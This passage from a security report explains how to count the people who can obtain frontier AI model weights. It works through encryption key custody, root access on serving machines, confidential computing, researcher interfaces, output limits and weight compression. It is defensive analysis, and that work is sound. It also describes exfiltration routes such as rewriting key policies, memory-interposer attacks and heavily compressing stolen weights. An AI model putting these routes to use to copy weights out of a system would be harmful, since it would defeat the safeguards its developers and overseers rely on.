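Some tools report routes that don't work. BloodHound's arrows predict what a system will allow, but Robbins acknowledges that its data collector for Windows networks can't gather firewall rules, so it may show a route that a firewall blocks. Other tools miss real routes. *SkyEye* (2025) points out that many AWS tools examine each identity separately, so they miss chains that run through several. haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* reports that five scanners covered between 7 and 93 percent of 57 known routes. This benchmark comes from a personal blog, so the exact figures deserve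 some caution, but a company could easily get a much lower count by choosing a different scanner.

An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a tool's output as either a maximum or a minimum. It would make sense to run more than one tool, test a sample of the routes they report, and ask the engineers which routes are missing.

### Why the count stops short of everyone

If effective access includes every conceivable route to the weights, the count is the population of the world, because anyone could in principle bribe Ana, steal her password, or spend ten years getting hired into her job.

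The formula already excludes the stranger who bribes Ana. Ana can make a copy alone, so a group of Ana and the stranger isn't minimal. Ana does count, and the fact that she can be bribed is a reason to keep the number of people like her small. Excluding the other two routes requires limits on effort. An auditor can assign a cost, a time and a chance of detection to each arrow, then count only the people with a route whose totals stay within the stated limits. For example, a 30-day limit would exclude the ten-year career plan.

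People have tried to put numbers on such routes. Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaaniche (1999), in *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security*, estimated the effort an attacker would need to exploit the weaknesses in a privilege graph, and used these estimates to monitor a large real system for nearly two years. RAND asked its experts how feasible each attack would be for each of its five classes of attacker, and published rough averages of their answers. Estimates like these are partly guesswork, but they make the guesses explicit so that other people can dispute them.

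Detection can remove people from the count even when their route works. Suppose copying out the weights in the eight-node example takes twelve hours. Chloe's password reset locks Ana out, and on a working day Ana would probably call the help desk within an hour or two, before the transfer finished. If the definition requires a complete copy before anyone notices, Chloe no longer counts and the total falls from four to three. An output limit, which caps how much data can leave the system in a given time, would slow every route and make detection more likely.

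The count also depends on the period it covers. Ana will go on holiday at some point in the year, and Chloe will then have plenty of time. The count could be three for an ordinary working day and four for the year, even though nobody's permissions change. A company can state both numbers along with their limits. It should also give the count without the detection limit, because that limit depends on the company's own opinion of how quickly it would notice a theft.

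## Storage read rights and encryption key custody

The eight-node example had a single key that each person either could or could not use. Real storage systems use at least two keys per file, and usually no employee holds any of them. Some employees have permission to ask a service to use the keys, and others write the rules on who may ask. A developer can therefore give several accurate counts of who has access to the same stored file.

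### Envelope encryption

The key that encrypts the weights is only 32 bytes, but anyone who has it and the encrypted file can recover the whole model. Engineers usually protect this key, called the data key, by encrypting it with a second key, called the master key. This is known as envelope encryption. The master key stays in a key management system, a service that stores keys and uses them for people and programs whose requests satisfy its rules.

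If W is the weights, d the data key and m the master key, the storage system keeps two items side by side:

C = Encrypt(d, W) and E = Encrypt(m, d)

Amazon's cloud is a convenient example because AWS documents each step. When a program saves a file:

1. The storage service asks the key management system for a data key.
2. The key management system generates one and sends it back in two forms, plain and encrypted under the master key.
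3. The storage service encrypts the file with the plain data key, then erases that key from memory as soon as it can.
4. It stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted file.

When someone asks to read the file:

1. The storage service sends the encrypted data key to the key management system.
2. If the person has permission to decrypt, the key management system decrypts the data key with the master key and returns it.
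3. The storage service decrypts the file, hands it over and erases the plain data key again.

The key service sends the 32-byte data key to where the weights are, so AWS customers don't have to send their data through the service. Replacing the master key also takes little computation, because only the data key needs encrypting again. For the same reason, a developer can easily encrypt one data key under two master keys, perhaps one for daily use and one for recovery. Anyone who can use either master key can then decrypt the weights, so an auditor who checks only the everyday key will miss people who can use only the recovery key.

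### What "encrypted in storage" means

Amazon's storage service has automatically encrypted every new file since January 2023, and by default it also manages the keys. According to AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption*, the service decrypts files for anyone with permission to read them. The encryption protects against someone who steals the disks but not against an employee with a read right, so under this arrangement everyone with a storage read right has effective access.

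A developer can instead choose a master key that has its own access rules. AWS then allows a download only if the requester has permission both to read the file and to decrypt with the key.

The developer can also encrypt the weights before uploading them, so that the storage service receives only ciphertext, meaning scrambled data. AWS's *Default encryption FAQ* confirms this. Someone with only a read right gets a scrambled copy, which is harmless as long as they can't decrypt it. But suppose an engineer downloads the ciphertext in March, loses the read right in April and gets permission to use the key in June. He can then decrypt the weights, even though he never held both permissions at once. A count for the year therefore has to combine permissions from different months, which few permission reports do.

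### Four groups of people

Suppose a company uses a separate master key, and ten employees have some permission over the stored weights or the key.

| Person | Can read the file | Can use the key | Can change the rules for | Usable copy, acting alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid, Grace, Ivan | Yes | No | Neither | No |
| Jia, Kofi | Yes | Yes | Neither | Yes |
| Hana | Yes | No | The key | Yes |
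| Lena | No | Yes | The file | Yes |
| Marco | No | Yes | Neither | No |
| Noor | No | No | Both | Yes |
| Omar | No | No | The key | No |

Six people can read the encrypted file. That count includes Farid, Grace and Ivan, who can't decrypt it, and leaves out Lena and Noor, who could get a usable copy. Four people can use the key, including Marco, who can't read the file. The two counts don't determine how many people can do both, because the groups could have anywhere from zero to four members in common.

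Two employees, Jia and Kofi, can download usable weights right now, and the company would probably want to publish that figure. But Hana, Lena and Noor could each grant themselves whatever permission they lack and then do the same, so the correct count of people who could get the weights acting alone is five. Omar can also change permissions, but he is not included because he can let himself use the key but has no way to reach the file.

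Write R for the people who can read the file and K for those who can use the key. Write R′ and K′ for the people who can change the rules for each. The count is then

N = |(R ∪ R′) ∩ (K ∪ K′)|

or everyone who can get at the file, now or after changing a rule, and can also get at the key. Eight people meet the first condition and seven the second, with five in both groups. If the definition allows one accomplice, the count rises to all ten, because any of the three who can only reach the file could team up with Marco or Omar. The permission graph may add others, such as a help-desk worker who can reset Kofi's password.

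### Finding the rule-writers

When someone creates a key in AWS's web console, they can name key administrators and key users separately. Administrators can manage the key but have no permission to encrypt or decrypt with it. But AWS's *Default key policy* warns that administrators can change the key's policy to give themselves or anyone else that permission. Separating the roles still has some value, because an administrator who wants the weights has to change the policy first, and somebody may notice.

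People who manage a key's tags (labels often used for things like billing) are easier to overlook, but they may also be able to control access to the key, because access rules can depend on tags. The AWS console also grants administrators some permissions by pattern, such as every operation whose name begins with "Update". When AWS introduces a new operation that fits a pattern, existing administrators get permission to use it without anyone at the company editing the policy.

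If a program creates the key and nobody supplies a policy, AWS applies a default policy whose single statement gives the company's AWS account full access and lets other permission rules in the account determine who may use the key. An auditor therefore cannot identify those people from the key's policy alone. AWS's *Examining the key policy* explains that this arrangement lets the account's administrators control access, and that if the policy shares the key with another organization's account, administrators there can pass the permission on to their own staff. The developer may not know how many of those staff have access.

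A company can shut its account administrators out by writing a stricter key policy, but it risks locking itself out too. If the policy names only one user and somebody deletes that user, the company has to ask AWS support to restore control. At the highest of its five security levels, RAND calls for no recovery system at all, so losing the password or security key means losing the data forever. Any recovery procedure is also an access path, so the people who can start it belong in the count.

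### Holding a key and asking a service to use it

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and does the encrypting and decrypting itself. AWS keeps its customers' master keys in HSMs and never lets the keys leave unencrypted, so customers have to call the service to use one. A developer that relies on this could truthfully say that no employee has a copy of the master key, even if 40 employees could have the weights decrypted on request.

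The difference between having a copy of a key and having permission to use it matters mainly for what can happen later. The developer can withdraw a permission, and the key service can log each use. Someone with a copy of the key and the ciphertext can decrypt the weights years later on a private computer, without the service logging it. A count of people who can get a usable copy today should still include people with either kind of access. The HSM also protects only the master key, since the service has to release the data key unencrypted for anyone to decrypt the weights.

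Logs let an auditor compare the people who could have decrypted the weights with those who did, but they have gaps. AWS offers an option that cuts the cost of key requests by up to 99 percent, because the storage service reuses an intermediate key for a limited time instead of calling the key service for every file. The log then identifies only the storage bucket, which holds many files, rather than the individual file. A short list of names in a log is therefore weak evidence that few people have read the weights.

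Some developers may prefer to keep the master key themselves. AWS lets a customer use a key that stays outside Amazon's cloud, for example in an HSM in the customer's own data center. The developer then has to trust the provider's staff less, but someone at the developer has to run the device, and the count must include those people along with the people who write the key's access rules. A customer can also create a key elsewhere and import a copy into AWS. AWS protects the copy like any other master key, but the customer remains responsible for the original. If the original is in a safe, the people who can open the safe have custody of the key, and a count based on the cloud's permission records won't include them. A developer can also split a key among several people so that none of them can use it alone, which is a form of two-person rule.

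A key's owner can also release it only to a program, and not to any person. AWS describes a design on its Compute Blog that lets a model's owner allow a customer to run an encrypted model in an isolated part of a machine, and later withdraw permission. If the design works as intended, nobody at the customer can read the weights. Somebody still decides which programs may receive the key, so the number of people who write the access rules doesn't fall to zero.

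For its fifth security level, RAND proposed in 2024 keeping the weights themselves inside a specialized HSM that would run the model but be unable to output the weights. Neither a read right nor permission to use a key would then get anyone a copy. RAND knew of no existing device that could do this.

### RAND's requirements

RAND's first level allows 128-bit encryption. The second requires 256-bit encryption, a key management system, and authentication for the decryption keys, with protection "beyond just programmatic access control".

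Programmatic access control means that software checks a person's permissions before letting them in. Anyone who can edit the permissions list or tamper with the software can get the data. RAND's example of a stronger control is a key generated from a password, a physical device or both. An attacker who gets past the software check still can't decrypt anything without the password or the device. With such a key, Hana could not simply add herself to the list of key users, and the count for our company would fall.

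Amazon's default storage encryption meets the 256-bit requirement but doesn't seem to meet the authentication requirement, since anyone whose login has read rights gets decrypted files. A developer's statement that it uses 256-bit encryption is therefore a weak claim. The authentication requirement is also hard to apply to a serving fleet, because machines restart at all hours with nobody there to type a password. The program that loads the weights has to prove its own identity instead, and the people who can act as that program must be included in the count.

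RAND also restricts who can change the access rules. At the second level, it classes changes to any code or configuration file that affects the system's security as sensitive interactions, alongside direct access to the weights. Only relevant employees may make these changes, they must log in with a hardware security key, and the system must record what they do. At the third level, the machines that store encryption keys can't be shared with other organizations or used for less secure purposes.

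### What OpenAI and Anthropic have described

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is an early public account of such a system. It covers the supercomputers on Microsoft's Azure cloud that the company then used for research. OpenAI had built an internal service, AccessManager, that sent each access request to approvers chosen by policy. Access to the storage that held model weights required more than one approval and expired after a set time unless someone renewed it. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest narrow roles to requesters, so that they wouldn't ask for more access than they needed, and humans checked the suggestions.

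OpenAI's account of access to its weights mostly concerns the right to read them from storage. OpenAI wrote that it used key management services for credentials and other secrets, but it didn't mention encryption keys for the weights. It is therefore unclear whether an approved researcher needed separate permission to decrypt the weights or whether the storage service decrypted them automatically. It is also unclear who could edit AccessManager's policies. Changes to infrastructure code needed approval from several people, which would have constrained anyone editing the policies if the policies were part of that code. OpenAI allowed exceptions to its controls where research required them, provided other safeguards compensated.

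Eight months later, OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) linked to the same account and reported significant investment in protecting unreleased weights. In an undated statement on security for its projects with national governments, OpenAI lists "hardware-backed security" and "strong cryptographic safeguards" among its protections. Those phrases could equally refer to HSMs that hold the keys to the weights or to employees' login devices.

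The public version of the October 2026 edition of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap does not mention key custody. Anthropic redacts that version, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, and gives the full text to all full-time employees and its board. An earlier list of candidate projects, from February 2026, included a study of whether Anthropic could use confidential computing throughout the research and development of its models, which suggests that it was not yet doing so. None of these documents gives the number of people who can decrypt the weights or change the rules for the keys.

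### After decryption

A count based on read rights and keys covers only encrypted copies of the weights. It leaves out anyone who can read a serving machine's memory or open a folder that holds a decrypted copy.

Suppose the company in the table takes away everyone's right to read the file or use the key, and gives both rights only to the program that starts the model. The count of people who could act alone falls from five to one, because only Noor can still rewrite both sets of rules. If 30 engineers have root on the serving machines, the count under this definition is still one, though all 30 may be able to reach the weights.

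## Administrators of the machines that hold decrypted weights

The 30 engineers with root access were not in the last count because they had no rights over the stored file or its key. They matter because the weights are unencrypted in an accelerator's memory while the model runs.

A technique called homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), it is not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models need.

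### Why root reaches the weights

On an ordinary server, a root user controls the operating system that keeps programs separate, and so can generally inspect, impersonate or replace the program that runs the model. The accelerator has its own memory, but it takes instructions from software on the server it is plugged into, and the root user controls that software too.

The weights also pass through the host's memory on their way to the accelerator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says that a sufficiently privileged party can read them there. The hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into several virtual ones, has enough privilege to do so. An engineer with root inside a virtual machine controls only that machine, but an engineer with root on the physical machine can ordinarily read all the virtual machines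 on it. An auditor who asks only for a virtual machine's list of administrators will miss anyone with root on the physical machine.

Reading the weights is easier than copying them off the server. Root access to a server doesn't remove an output limit that separate hardware enforces. Root access often lets someone edit or switch off the logs on that server, though, so an auditor should rely on logs that the server sends to another system.

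### Four roles

Both training clusters and serving fleets need people in the following roles, though one person may fill several of them.

| Role | Work | Usual route to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Node administrator | Sets up and repairs individual machines | Root on those machines |
| Cluster or scheduler administrator | Runs the software that assigns programs to machines | Can start a program with full rights on any machine in the cluster |
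| On-call reliability engineer | Fixes urgent faults at any hour | Root on whichever machine is failing |
| Image approver | Approves the machine image, the template from which machines start | Can add software that runs as root on every machine |

Image approvers are the easiest to overlook, because they may have no login on any machine that holds the weights. RAND's third security level calls for developers to frequently compare running software with a protected reference copy. That check should reveal a change an administrator makes to one machine, but not a change an approver puts in the reference copy. RAND's second level lists reliability engineers among the employees who need training in how configuration mistakes can expose the weights.

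In a training cluster, thousands of machines work on one job and a single failure can halt it, so node administrators and on-call engineers often need to log in. They can reach the weights of a model that the company hasn't released and may not have finished testing. A serving fleet holds finished models, usually at more sites, and has to answer customers at all hours. The two groups of administrators may hardly overlap, in which case counting only those of the serving fleet would leave out most of the people who could have copied the same model a month earlier. Researchers who submit jobs without root access have a separate route to the weights.

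### Sites and shifts

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one administrator on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each. Keeping two on duty takes nine, before anyone goes on holiday. If a company has c central administrators and s sites, with d people always on duty at each site, the number with root is at least

N = c + s × ⌈168d / 40⌉

where the half-brackets mean "rounded up".

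Suppose there are 15 central administrators, and keeping two people on duty at each of six sites takes nine people per site. The total is 15 + 6 × 9 = 69. If one remote team of nine covers all six sites, the total is 24. The smaller team is probably better for protecting the weights. A login stolen from the remote team would open every site, but a thief needs only one, because each site has a full copy.

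Both totals exceed RAND's third-level limit of 20 people able to copy the weights. To meet that limit, a company with a large serving fleet would need to run the fleet with very few administrators or stop root access from giving access to the weights.

Many companies use an on-call rota instead of fixed shifts, with each engineer taking a week at a time. Everyone on the rota needs root during their week, and whether they count for the rest of the year depends on how the company handles temporary access.

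### What one machine yields

A large model may not fit on one server. Asad and Grunseid's test server had eight B200 chips with 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, or about 1.46 terabytes in all. The four-bit version of Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, would barely fit. The 5.6-terabyte version would need four such servers, so an administrator with root access to only one of them would get about a quarter of the weights.

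RAND warned that a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous, but that depends on how the engineers divide the model across servers. If each server holds a strip of every layer, one server's share is unlikely to be much use alone. Many large models contain groups of weights called experts and use only a few of them for each word. A server might hold all the weights used for every word plus a quarter of the experts, which could work as a weaker model.

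Splitting a model across servers removes few people from the count, because administrators seldom have root on just one server. It would remove more if the company gave different people root on different servers and made sure that none of them could assemble a full set of weights. Newer hardware also puts more of a model in one place. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system has 72 accelerators in a single rack. If each has 288 gigabytes of memory, as the previous generation's B300 does, the rack could hold three full-size copies of Kimi K3.

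### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing, which is meant to keep the weights from even a machine's administrators, runs the model in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, and Anthropic set out a reference design in their 2025 paper. In outline:

1. The developer's engineers write a program that loads and runs the model. When they build it, their tools compute a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
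2. The developer instructs its key management system to release the data key only to a program with that measurement.
3. An administrator starts the program inside a TEE on a serving machine. The hardware stops everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from reading the program's memory, and it disables debugging tools.
4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware then signs an attestation document, which contains the measurement and the public key.
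5. The key management system checks the signature and the measurement. If both are right, it encrypts the data key with the public key and sends it back. Only the program in the TEE has the private key needed to open it.
6. The program decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out only the answers.

The accelerator must also be inside the protected area. For this, recent NVIDIA chips start in a confidential mode, produce their own attestation reports, and receive the weights over an encrypted link.

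The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. If the design works, someone with root on the host can only get an encrypted file and switch the machine off. Node administrators, cluster administrators and on-call engineers would then no longer count as people who can act alone. Neither would the people who approve the host's machine image, unless they also approve the program inside the TEE.

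### Who remains in the count

The developers of the approved program could still write it to leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also call the build environment a lucrative target, since someone who controls it can add malicious code to the program. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which several parties build the program separately and check that the results are identical.

Anyone who can edit the key's rules also remains in the count. An administrator could start an old version of the program and exploit a flaw in it if the company found the flaw but forgot to withdraw that version's permission to get the key.

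The earlier company is an example of how large the effect can be. It had 30 engineers with root, and Noor could rewrite the rules for both the file and the key. Hana and Omar could change only the key's rules, and Lena only the file's. Suppose eight more engineers write the program that runs the model, three others build that program, and any of the eleven could secretly change it without help.

| Serving machines | Can act alone | Can act with at most one accomplice |
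|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42 | 45 |
| Confidential, with the key in an outside key service | 12 | 45 |
| Confidential, with the key only inside the TEE | 11 | 11 |

With the key in an outside service, the 30 engineers can no longer act alone, but the number of people who could obtain the weights with one accomplice doesn't change. Each engineer can still copy the encrypted file from a machine, and Omar or Hana can still change the rules so that someone can decrypt it. A developer could truthfully announce that the number of people able to act alone had fallen from 42 to 12, but a foreign intelligence service prepared to recruit two people would have as many candidates as before.

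If the key never leaves the TEE, Noor, Hana and Omar have no key rules to rewrite, and the engineers can't use the encrypted file. The eleven people who write and build the program still count as having access, because the company will sometimes have to update it.

### RAND's conditions

The table's last row is close to what RAND requires at its fourth security level, which sets three conditions for confidential computing:

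- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks.
- A key generated inside the TEE, and stored only there, must encrypt the weights.
- The TEE must run only signed code that the developer has specified and audited in advance, and that code may output nothing except the model's responses.

RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet meet the first condition. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the second condition as effectively requiring the key management system to run inside the TEE. They warn that this is hard on some current platforms, where a TEE has no permanent storage, so the system would lose its keys if it were switched off. The audit in the third condition should make it harder for one of the eleven to add a leak unnoticed, though auditors can miss things.

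The 2025 paper covers only inference, which is running a finished model. If training happens on ordinary machines, the administrators of the training cluster can still reach the weights before anyone encrypts them for serving. For the most dangerous models, the paper suggests either training inside a TEE or hardening the training machines and destroying the unencrypted copy afterward.

The paper describes design principles and doesn't say that Anthropic runs such a system. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents its own open design, calls the paper a high-level overview without a deployable implementation, but says Apple has deployed a comparable system, Private Cloud Compute.

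### Current chips and the cost in speed

Confidential computing on accelerators has improved since RAND called it nascent. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 left its own memory and the direct links between chips unprotected. The later Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, encrypts those links.

Sources disagree about whether weights stay encrypted in Blackwell's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do, but Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say the chip blocks outside access to the memory without encrypting it. Yin and Wang's account fits their measurements better, since work inside the chip ran at almost full speed. Either arrangement should keep out a root user on the host, so the difference matters more for someone who can physically probe the chip.

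Yin and Wang also found a gap in attestation on the eight-chip B300 server. The host runs the software that controls the switches between chips, and the program in the TEE can't verify that software or its settings. Yin and Wang don't show that an administrator could use this gap to get the weights, but a careful auditor would want to know whether one could before removing the people who run those switches from the count.

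NVIDIA has since extended the technology. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that on October 21 the company launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run protected models on dedicated servers in other companies' clouds. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* describes the Vera Rubin system, which extends the protection to a whole rack.

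Other makers' chips may lack an equivalent. According to elsiejang1's newsletter post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the accelerator itself. Anthropic uses TPUs as well as Amazon's and NVIDIA's chips. If a developer serves the same model on protected and unprotected chips, the administrators of the unprotected ones stay in the count.

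The measured cost in speed depends heavily on the software:

| Study | Work | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Serving, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Serving, unmodified software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang, B300 | Serving | 13–27% |

Most of the loss in serving comes from moving data between the host and the accelerator. Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of it in one test by changing a single setting. Both pairs of authors work for confidential computing companies, which have a reason to want to report low losses, but they also published their higher figures.

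Neither study measured traffic between servers, which a model too large for one machine would need. The largest model Asad and Grunseid list has 397 billion parameters, about a seventh of Kimi K3's total. The overhead could therefore be higher for a frontier model spread over several servers.

Confidential mode also removes tools that engineers use to keep the service running. On NVIDIA's chips, it disables detailed performance tracing because the traces could reveal protected data. An on-call engineer facing a strange fault may want to restart the program in a debugging mode that allows inspection. If the key service will release the key to a program in that mode, the engineer again counts as having access to the weights.

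Physical attacks are a further limit. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers attached a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and used it to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments and to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reported that neither intended to issue a fix. Someone has to install the device by hand, so *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers machines in tightly guarded data centers more resistant. A remote administrator would need help from someone inside the building.

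## Researchers who can run their own code on the weights

Confidential computing keeps administrators away from the weights by running only code that the developer has approved. This suits a serving fleet, where the same program runs for weeks, but researchers write new programs every day, and many of them have to run on the model itself.

### How a job gives access to the weights

A researcher on a shared cluster usually submits a program to the scheduler as a job. The job runs under a software account that can read the stored weights and have them decrypted. It loads the weights into the accelerators and runs the researcher's code, which can save the weights to a file as easily as it can print an answer. The researcher therefore has effective access without permission to read the stored file, permission to use the decryption key, or root access to the machine.

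In the permission graph, the researcher has an arrow to the account that runs the job. In the eight-node example, Ben reached the weights in much the same way, by acting as the loader. An auditor who lists only the accounts with read rights will find the job account but miss the people who can submit jobs under it. Those people may include the whole research department. Any AI agents that submit jobs can reach the weights the same way.

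Some research needs less access than this. Testing how well a model answers exam questions requires only its answers. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, has to read and change the weights, and it often produces another full-size copy. An engineer debugging a failed training run may need to look at the numbers in individual layers. Interpretability researchers study how the network works inside, so they need its internal signals and often the weights too. They also invent new measurements as they work, so it is hard to list in advance what they should be allowed to do.

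RAND says that many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability software, give full access to the weights. None of these workflows would meet RAND's third security level.

### RAND's three interfaces

At that level, RAND wants authorized users to work through one of three kinds of interface instead of reading the weights directly, though a developer's security team could reject some of these or add others.

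The first kind offers only functions that the security team has reviewed and judged hard to abuse. Customers already use one that takes in text and returns text. RAND proposes two more for fine-tuning, open only to trusted researchers. One takes an input in numerical form and returns the output of the model's last layer. The other runs the calculation backward, taking error signals for the last layer and returning the matching signals for the input. An interpretability researcher who wanted a signal from the middle of the model would need another function, which the security team would also have to review.

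The review has to be strict, because a function can reveal the weights without copying the file. If a function returns one weight at a time, someone can call it repeatedly until they have them all. Even a public API can leak some weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work that recovered a model's exact final layer through one. One layer is far from a usable model, though, so people who can only call reviewed functions should not be counted.

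The second kind of interface lets researchers run any code they like on a secure server, but the server can send out only a small amount of data. RAND suggests limiting output for all users combined to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year.

The third kind is an isolated network. Engineers can run any code and see unlimited output, but the machines have no outside connections and nobody may bring a storage device into or out of the room. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work but expensive and hard to scale. This setup relies on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper, and RAND expects that ruling out hidden digital devices will become harder. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so anyone who leaves these engineers out of the count is relying on security searches to find such a card.

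In 2024, RAND proposed limits of 100 people with output-limited access, 50 who work directly on the weights in an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies. These numbers are not measurements of any developer's staff. RAND doesn't say whether the groups may overlap. A developer at all three limits would have 170 people with one of these kinds of access if the groups don't overlap, and 100 if the smaller groups are part of the largest. It could also truthfully say that only 20 people can copy the weights.

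### What the output limits allow

RAND's example of an output-limited server has one connection for sending in code and data and another for results, limited to 400 kilobytes an hour. Over a year, the second connection could carry

400 KB × 24 × 365 ≈ 3.5 GB

which is 0.35 percent of a one-terabyte model. That is well within the 1 percent total, and someone sending out the whole model would need about 285 years.

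The limit of 400 kilobytes an hour is 111 bytes, or about 890 bits, per second. RAND writes that researchers "cannot read more than about 100 bits per second". If that describes the limit, RAND probably confused bits with bytes, but it could also be an estimate of how fast people read. Either way, the connection can carry plain text faster than anyone could read it.

RAND goes on to suggest a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with a hard cap on the number of accounts, for example 50. These figures don't fit the earlier ones. A single 400-kilobyte connection carries only about 290 megabytes a month. And if all 50 people used their full quotas, they could send out

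50 × 1 GB × 12 = 600 GB

a year, or 60 percent of a one-terabyte model. The 1 percent total would allow 10 GB. To stay within it, a developer would have to cut each person's quota to about 17 megabytes a month.

RAND defends the quota by arguing that even if several researchers sent out weights nonstop, the theft would take too long to be feasible or useful. That is clearly right for one person, who would need 83 years to send out a terabyte, but fifty people would need 20 months. An attacker is unlikely to recruit 50 researchers, but an intruder who controlled the login system might be able to use all their accounts.

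### How small a useful copy can be

RAND warns that a thief might need only a four-bit copy or a quarter of the model. If the model uses two bytes per weight, each of these reduces the data to steal by a factor of four. Together they make it 16 times smaller, reducing one terabyte to 62.5 GB, which 50 people with full quotas could send out in less than six weeks. RAND recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, and preferably smaller still.

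Brown and colleagues measured how much further compression can go. Developers normally compress a model so that it costs less to run, which limits how far they can shrink it. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. In one test, the researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After repair training on about 0.01 percent as much text as the original was trained on, the model scored 54.9 percent on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. The researchers call the compression 16-fold, although going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

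A model with 7 billion weights did worse. At about 1.5 bits per weight its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, and at three bits it still lost five points. It received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the two tests don't show whether larger models are harder to compress.

They also suggest that a Llama model with 70 billion weights could shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. They base this estimate on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals. They didn't fully evaluate the compressed model, so it may not work nearly as well as the match implies. Even a 70-billion-weight model is small by frontier standards. A cautious developer should plan for a 14-fold reduction and treat the 160-fold figure as a warning that larger reductions may be possible.

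Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Hiding marks in the weights to record where and when a copy was in use worked better. The marks survived further training, but the researchers didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove them. Marks like these might help trace a theft to one data center, but they wouldn't reduce the number of people who could commit it.

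### When a limited user leaves the count

Let q be the amount of data one person can send out per month, and Q the limit on everyone's total. Let T be the number of months for which the weights stay worth stealing, S the size of the smallest useful copy, and k the number of accomplices that the definition allows. A group of k + 1 people can send out at most (k + 1) × q per month, or Q if that is lower. A limited user therefore leaves the count when

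min((k + 1) × q, Q) × T < S

Suppose a secret model is the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, and stays worth stealing for two years. Each researcher has a quota of 1 GB a month, with no limit on the total.

| Smallest useful copy | Size | People needed within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, 16 bits per weight | 5,600 GB | 234 |
| Complete, 4 bits per weight | 1,400 GB | 59 |
| Complete, 1.15 bits per weight | 403 GB | 17 |
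| A quarter of the weights, 4 bits each | 350 GB | 15 |
| Complete, 0.1 bits per weight | 35 GB | 2 |

If 50 people have quotas and a thief needs a complete four-bit copy, none of them counts as having access, however many accomplices the definition allows. If a quarter of the model is enough, the count stays at zero until the definition allows 14 accomplices, when it rises to 50. If the 160-fold estimate is correct, all 50 count even if the definition allows only one accomplice.

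The limit on the total does more to keep people out of the count than the personal quotas do. At one percent of the four-bit size per year, it allows 14 GB a year, or 28 GB over two years, which is less than the smallest copy in the table. But if the developer divides the yearly allowance among 100 researchers, each gets under 12 MB a month.

The result applies to one model. A secret model with 30 billion weights would take up 15 GB at four bits per weight, so one researcher could send it out in 15 months. RAND acknowledges that such limits may no longer be workable if much smaller models become dangerous.

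The limit also has to cover every route by which data can leave. If a researcher's job can write to a shared folder that other machines can read without a limit, the quota on the main connection makes no difference. Anyone who can raise a quota or approve an exemption can lift the limit for themselves, so they should be counted unless someone else has to approve the change.

### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

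Anthropic uses what it calls egress bandwidth controls to limit the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these controls as preliminary and more experimental than the other measures it highlights, many of which follow established practice elsewhere. The controls also help detect unusual traffic, which the company's security systems can block.

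Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being noticed. Setting up the limits had already forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still listed the limits first among its notable protections for the weights, but it described their benefit more modestly, as making large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect.

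Neither document gives the rate, so outsiders can't use the formula above to decide whether Anthropic's researchers belong in the count. In the 2025 report, Anthropic said it was still reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its security controls, but it didn't say whether any of them applied to the limits on outgoing data. A researcher with an exception to those limits would have to be counted as if the limits didn't exist.

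RAND's fourth security level calls for hardware limits, such as low-capacity cables, on all continuous connections out of the protected area, including those that carry customers' answers. As an example, RAND suggests limiting the data sent out each year to 5 percent of the size of the weights, though it says more research is needed to set the figure. For a model the size of Kimi K3, that is 280 GB a year if the developer uses the 16-bit size, or 70 GB with the four-bit size. A developer that announces a percentage should therefore also say which size it means.

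### What the limits cost researchers

RAND says its experts had a heated debate about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would do little harm to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would do severe harm.

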